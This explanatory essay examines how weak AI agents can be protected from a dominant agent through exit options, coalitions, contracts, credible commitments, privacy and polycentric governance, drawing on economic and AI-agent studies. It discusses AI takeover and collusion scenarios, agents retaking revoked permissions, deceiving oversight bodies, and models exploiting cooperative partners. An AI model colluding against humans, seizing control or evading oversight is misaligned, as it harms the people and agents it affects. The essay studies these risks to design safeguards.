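The owner of a dominant agent could stop it from exploiting weaker ones, but may not want to, because the owner keeps the gains. The weaker agents therefore need restraints that work even when the owner is selfish. Each known restraint has a limit, and most fail when the gap in capability becomes large enough.

### Leaving

An agent that is free to refuse a deal won't knowingly accept less than it would get by refusing (its outside option), so a good outside option limits what a dominant agent can take without force. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models world trade around this limit. In the model, a hegemon supplies something other countries need, such as payment services, and threatens to cut off any country that rejects its demands for money, trade restrictions or political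 concessions. A country will comply only if that leaves it better off than losing access. The hegemon's power over a country is therefore the gap between how well off the country is with access and without it.

Using the hegemon's service tends to widen this gap. A payment system is more useful when more people use it, so as countries move to the hegemon's system, their own become too small to be good substitutes. The hegemon has reason to speed this up, for example by subsidising its exports or demanding that its customers use less of their domestic alternatives. A dominant agent might likewise offer its scanner for free partly because the others will then stop maintaining their own.

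Suppose a dominant agent runs a marketplace that is worth 10 a round to each of nine weak agents and costs nothing to run. Each weak agent could instead use its own trading system, which is worth 4 if kept in use and 1 if neglected. An agent that joins the marketplace neglects its own system.

| Arrangement | Dominant agent gets | Each weak agent gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agents join and pay nothing | 0 | 10 | 90 |
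| Weak agents join and then have to pay 9 | 81 | 1 | 90 |
| Weak agents stay out | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Weak agents join after a binding promise to charge only 5 | 45 | 5 | 90 |

Once the weak agents depend on the marketplace, the dominant agent can charge them 9, which is predation because they would have had 4 without it. If they foresee this, they stay out, and the dominant agent gets nothing. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every country foresees this and cuts all ties with the hegemon. They all end up worse off than if the hegemon could not coerce them and they had no need to defend themselves. Each country also ignores the harm it does to the others by leaving and shrinking the shared system. A hegemon that can commit to limiting its demands avoids this outcome, and both it and the other countries gain.

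How well the threat of leaving works depends heavily on how much of the supply the dominant party controls. Suppose that buyers can switch between suppliers with an elasticity of substitution of 2. In a standard model of such markets, losing suppliers with a combined share $s$ multiplies the cost of the input by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

so the cost doubles if the share is 50%, rises almost sevenfold at 85%, and rises twentyfold at 95%. Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between the last two figures, because the extra 10% of supply could be a workable alternative for a medium-sized country. They estimate that the coalition led by the United States often controls more than 80% or 90% of the financial services available to a country it might target. Almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing.

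This suggests that countries can protect themselves at fairly low cost by maintaining a small alternative for the few inputs that the dominant supplier almost completely controls, while still buying from that supplier. The owners of weak agents could do the same by sending a tenth of their work through a second marketplace. But this defence is itself a public good, so each owner would rather let the others support the second marketplace.

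An agent or its owner must also notice a bad deal before leaving it, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't notice. The hegemon in this model can only withhold its own services. But an agent with enough force can punish others for leaving, as Athens did, and then their having a good alternative no longer limits what the stronger agent can take.

### Joining together

Weak agents that can't leave may still be able to resist as a group. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for the way people band together against anyone who tries to dominate them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which many agents, with human help, would pool their power to stop any one agent from seizing control. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state people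 create by giving up their power in return for protection. His main concern is protecting people from selfish AIs, but the same arrangement could protect weak agents from a dominant one.

Hendrycks acknowledges that the Leviathan is useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined. He also notes that power is often extremely concentrated, citing eight billionaires who own as much as the poorer half of the world's population.

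In practice, a coalition may fail well before it reaches that limit. Suppose nine weak agents each have a strength of 1, and a coalition wins if its combined strength is greater than the dominant agent's. If the dominant agent has a strength of 4, any five of the nine can beat it, so it has to bribe or frighten five into staying out. At a strength of 6, it needs to keep out only three, and at 8, only one. Each weak agent would also prefer the others to take the risk of fighting, just as members of a group would prefer to leave the punishment of free riders to others.

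A coalition can also become a danger to everyone outside it. Nine agents acting together have a combined strength of 9, and they may be no better for outsiders than one dominant agent. Hendrycks warns that helping AIs to cooperate would be catastrophic if they then colluded against humans. He thinks people would have to remain part of the cooperation, but doubts they would have much to offer advanced AIs in return. He still finds it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one powerful AI.

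Coalitions also take time to organise, so a short lead can matter as much as a large advantage in strength. Suppose that the leading agent needs $A$ days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable a rival. The rival needs $D$ days to prepare a defence, and it started $L$ days later. The attack comes before the defence is ready if

$$A < D + L$$

Whether a lead is dangerous depends on how long attacks and defences take to prepare. If an attack takes 10 days and the rival is 60 days behind, the rival loses even if it can build its defence in an hour. The same lead is harmless if attacks take a year and defences take a month. More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat each of them in time. Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because an agent that spends its time preparing one may be attacked first.

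Researchers who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether there will be one such system or several. There is a simple argument that several would be safer. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, people have a 10% chance of a good future. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share human values, and those may be able to protect people by forming alliances and bargaining with the others.

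The argument assumes that the chances are independent. If each of ten superintelligences has a 10% chance of sharing human values, the probability that at least one does is then about 65%. But if their developers all use similar training methods, the methods may work for all ten or for none, and the probability stays close to 10%. Several superintelligences could also fight a war that harms people, a risk that a single one would not create. The case for having several therefore looks strongest if they differ in how they were made and have good reason to avoid fighting. It provides little reassurance if one is so far ahead that it can ignore the rest.

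### Agreements that bind

A dominant agent may cooperate even if it isn't outnumbered, provided the rules of the interaction make cooperation its best choice. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of rules using six language models and four social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, so each can reward or punish the other's past actions. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. One version shows only what happened in the partner's own games. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which in theory helps players tell a cheat from someone who was punishing one.

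A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then doesn't risk being the only one to cooperate.

A contract makes payments between players depend on what they do. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both accept a contract that makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2. A player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

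The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Average of all models | Lowest-performing model overall (GPT-4o) | Highest-scoring model under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | −13% | 14% |
| Repetition | 59% | 50% | 65% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | 34% | 40% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | 26% | 32% |
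| Mediator | 70% | 24% | 87% |
| Contract | 80% | 45% | 114% |

Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. Tewolde and colleagues found that, without any of these rules, recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited it, leaving it worse off than if everyone had defected.

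Every rule raised GPT-4o above that level, so the restraints helped the weakest model as well as the group. Contracts produced the highest average score, but GPT-4o did about as well under simple repetition. The difference between its two scores is well within the margin of error. Contracts also left GPT-4o much further behind the top model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash. That model got more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, which was possible only if it received payments or took advantage of more cooperative partners.

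Mediators helped GPT-4o least, partly because it often failed to delegate to them. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. If weak agents can't use a restraint properly, it may mostly protect the agents that need it least.

The poor results for reputation are surprising because, in theory, reputation with a fuller record can support full cooperation as well as the other rules can. In practice, the fuller record made the results worse, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A dominant agent in a large market mostly meets strangers, so reputation is probably the restraint it would face most often.

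Tewolde and colleagues also simulated owners who gradually switch to whichever models earn more. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the population reached at least 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. This happened because models that often defected or made mistakes disappeared, not because any model learned to do better. GPT-4o's score against the final population was only 37% with contracts and 25% with mediators. An owner therefore benefits from the change only if they can switch to a better model.

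The games did not give any agent much more wealth or force than the others, and a large gap in either can defeat these rules. The theory behind the rules assumes that everyone prefers mutual cooperation to what they would otherwise get. This wasn't true of the rich but unproductive player in Hauser and colleagues' example, who did slightly better by staying out. A contract could solve this, since the poor player gains more than enough from cooperation to compensate the rich one.

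A gap in force is harder to overcome. The experiment's software made every payment automatically, but a dominant agent that controlled the payment system could refuse to pay. Contracts and mediators need an enforcer that the dominant agent can't override. Repeated interaction can work without one, but only if the weak agents can withhold something the dominant agent wants.

### Tying its own hands

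The dominant agent in the marketplace example would gain from a binding promise to charge only 5. Clayton and colleagues connect this result to the view that hegemons set up international organisations whose rules serve their own interests, for which they cite the political scientist John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001). In their model, even rules that restrict only the hegemon benefit it, because they give other countries less reason to cut ties with it. On this account, the institutions that Keohane hoped would outlast a hegemon are also useful to it at the height of its power.

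The dominant agent's promise not to raise its fee is unreliable if it would gain by breaking it. Suppose the nine weak agents have joined the marketplace and would need three rounds to rebuild their own systems. If the dominant agent raises its fee from 5 to 9, it collects an extra 108 before they can leave. A patient agent might still keep its promise to keep collecting 45 a round. But if it expects to shut down soon, it would have to make its promise credible by leaving a bond of more than 108 with someone it can't rob. The bond has to be larger if the weak agents need longer to rebuild, or if the dominant agent could also seize their computing time.

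In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme version of this problem, in which the United States seems likely to develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of rival countries. It isn't clear that AI could give a country such an advantage, but rivals that feared this might start a war to prevent it. The United States could make war less likely by convincing its rivals that it wouldn't use such power to destroy them.

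Spending money is a poor way to prove good intentions here, because a signal is convincing only if an aggressive state would be unwilling to send it. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready, so it would be willing to spend the money too. Public promises are somewhat better because breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters may not punish a leader for deceiving foreign adversaries, and other countries can't do much to punish a state that has become far stronger than they are.

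Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country outside its control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. This is the bond from the marketplace example on a much larger scale, with the same weakness. A deposit that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and a country with overwhelming force might be able to take it back.

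Removing the ability to attack would be the most convincing commitment. A country could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or reliably refuse to use them. It could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable. Rivals would also need evidence that the known systems are safe and won't help build a more dangerous successor, and that no secret systems exist.

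Intentions can change too. A new government may not feel bound by the last one's promises, and leaders who meant to show restraint may change their minds once they could dominate everyone. The owner of an AI agent can cause the same problem by replacing the model it runs on. Patell and Guest still think restraint becomes more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it. Rivals then need only enough reassurance to make war look like the worse option, and only until they can catch up.

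Software agents may find it easier than states to give up power in a way that others can check. A dominant agent on a shared machine could hand its administrator rights to an independent operator, and the other agents could see from the permission settings that it no longer had them. That commitment is fairly strong if the agent is just rich or good at bargaining, but much weaker if it is skilled enough to break into the machine and take the rights back.

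### Keeping information private

A weak agent can also get a worse deal by revealing too much. Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know both figures, but a seller that learns about the $1,000 limit has little reason to accept $500. Keeping such limits secret seems like an obvious way to protect weak agents from skilled bargainers.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI agents know more about each other. Ten models took part in auctions, negotiations over a single price and trades of several goods. In one condition, agents saw only coarse information, such as how another agent ranked the goods. In another, they saw everyone's exact costs and values.

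Full disclosure did the most consistent damage in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named a price at the same time and could not revise it. If a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 20, a bid of 80 and an asking price of 40 produce a sale at 60. But if both know how much there is to gain, the seller may ask for 90 and the buyer may offer 30, and there is no sale. Groups of Claude Opus 5.5 agents obtained 94.6% of the possible gains with coarse information but only 64.1% with full information. For Grok 4.7, the share fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Results also got worse by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points for all six pairings of different models tested.

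In trades of several goods, the effect of extra information depended on the model. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol agents' share of the possible gains fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents' share rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. Models that already found good trades used the information mainly to demand better terms, and some that had been missing good trades began to find them. With ten kinds of goods, which allowed many more possible trades, full information helped nine of the ten models.

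In some of the markets Erdogan and colleagues studied, one agent had more opportunity to increase its own gain at the expense of the total. When a GPT-6 Sol agent in that position learned the other agent's exact values, its share of the possible gains rose by 11.1 percentage points and the other agent's fell by 22.5. The study didn't report how stronger and weaker models fared against each other, so it can't directly show whether privacy protects weaker models.

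Disclosure also made it more valuable to go first. In negotiations that allowed only one offer and one response, GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer took 68.8% of the gains from completed deals under coarse information and 97.3% under full information. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share fell from 27.4% to 0.4%. In these negotiations, the agent making the offer took almost everything when it knew exactly how little the other would accept.

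Secrecy therefore seems most likely to protect a weak agent when the deal is simple and the other side has more bargaining power. In a complicated trade, secrecy may do the weak agent more harm by hiding opportunities that it isn't capable enough to find. A very skilled opponent might also work out the weak agent's secret limit from its offers, and then only the weak agent would not know the other side's limit. The agents could instead give their exact figures to a neutral mediator and not to each other. When Erdogan and colleagues had a mediator with full information propose trades, subject to both agents' approval, the results were close to the best possible. But the mediator was trying to maximise the total gain, so somebody would still have to decide how to divide it fairly.

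### Who should govern a population of agents

Most of these restraints need someone to run a mediator, enforce a contract or hold a deposit, which is relatively easy when all the agents belong to one organisation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent and can intervene anywhere in the system. When agents deal with agents run by customers, suppliers or strangers, failures can arise between organisations, where no single organisation has control.

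One proposal for restraining a dominant agent is to set fair rules for sharing resources. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers auctions as a way to allocate resources and settle conflicts between agents' preferences. An auction would stop a dominant agent from simply taking the whole computing queue, but an agent with a huge budget could still buy it, so the designer would also have to limit each agent's spending.

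People also disagree about whose permission an agent needs. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest on a conflict between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity argues that agents must identify themselves, and that a platform should decide where an agent may act, while the user decides on whose behalf it acts. A platform that had complete discretion and also ran the dominant agent could exclude its competitors. But if users' permission were always enough, a platform might be unable to keep out a predator whose owner approved of its behaviour.

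In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) points out that even if every deal is approved, nobody is responsible for the terms that emerge from thousands of them. In an experiment by Baronchelli and colleagues, groups of language models had to agree on a name for something. A group could develop a strong preference for one name even though none of its members had shown that preference individually. Markets could similarly come to favour certain prices or contract terms, and the cause wouldn't be found by inspecting each agent separately or checking whether its owner had approved its deals.

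Hobbes's solution to disorder was a single sovereign, and the AI equivalent would be one agent or institution with authority over all the rest. It could settle disputes between platforms and stop a dangerous process quickly. Speed may matter a great deal. In 2011, as Baronchelli recounts, two booksellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook was listed at more than $23 million. Olson also held that large populations need a ruler to keep order.

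A governing agent strong enough to control the dominant one becomes the dominant agent itself. The others could not leave its jurisdiction or form a stronger coalition. It could sell exemptions from its own rules, like the corrupt enforcer in the public goods game, and a single mistake in its instructions would affect everyone. The people it governed would need a way to remove it without its cooperation.

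Baronchelli rejects a single sovereign but expects several to emerge unless there is a deliberate effort to prevent it. A few large platforms would govern their own agents tightly, and nobody could settle disputes between them. Baronchelli prefers an arrangement modelled on markets, with different powers held by different institutions. The test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach a person with the authority to correct it. Virgilio Almeida and two coauthors make a similar proposal, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026). They favour polycentric governance, which spreads authority over several centres, with a role for people.

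On a shared computing cluster, for example, one body could set the rules for the queue, another could control permissions, and a third could hear complaints and order compensation. A dominant agent would then have to corrupt or overpower more than one of them to exploit the others safely. Decisions would be slower, so the body controlling permissions might need the power to suspend an agent for a day without waiting for the other two. The bodies would also have to be independent of one another. If all three relied on copies of the same AI model, an agent that found a way to deceive one could probably deceive them all.
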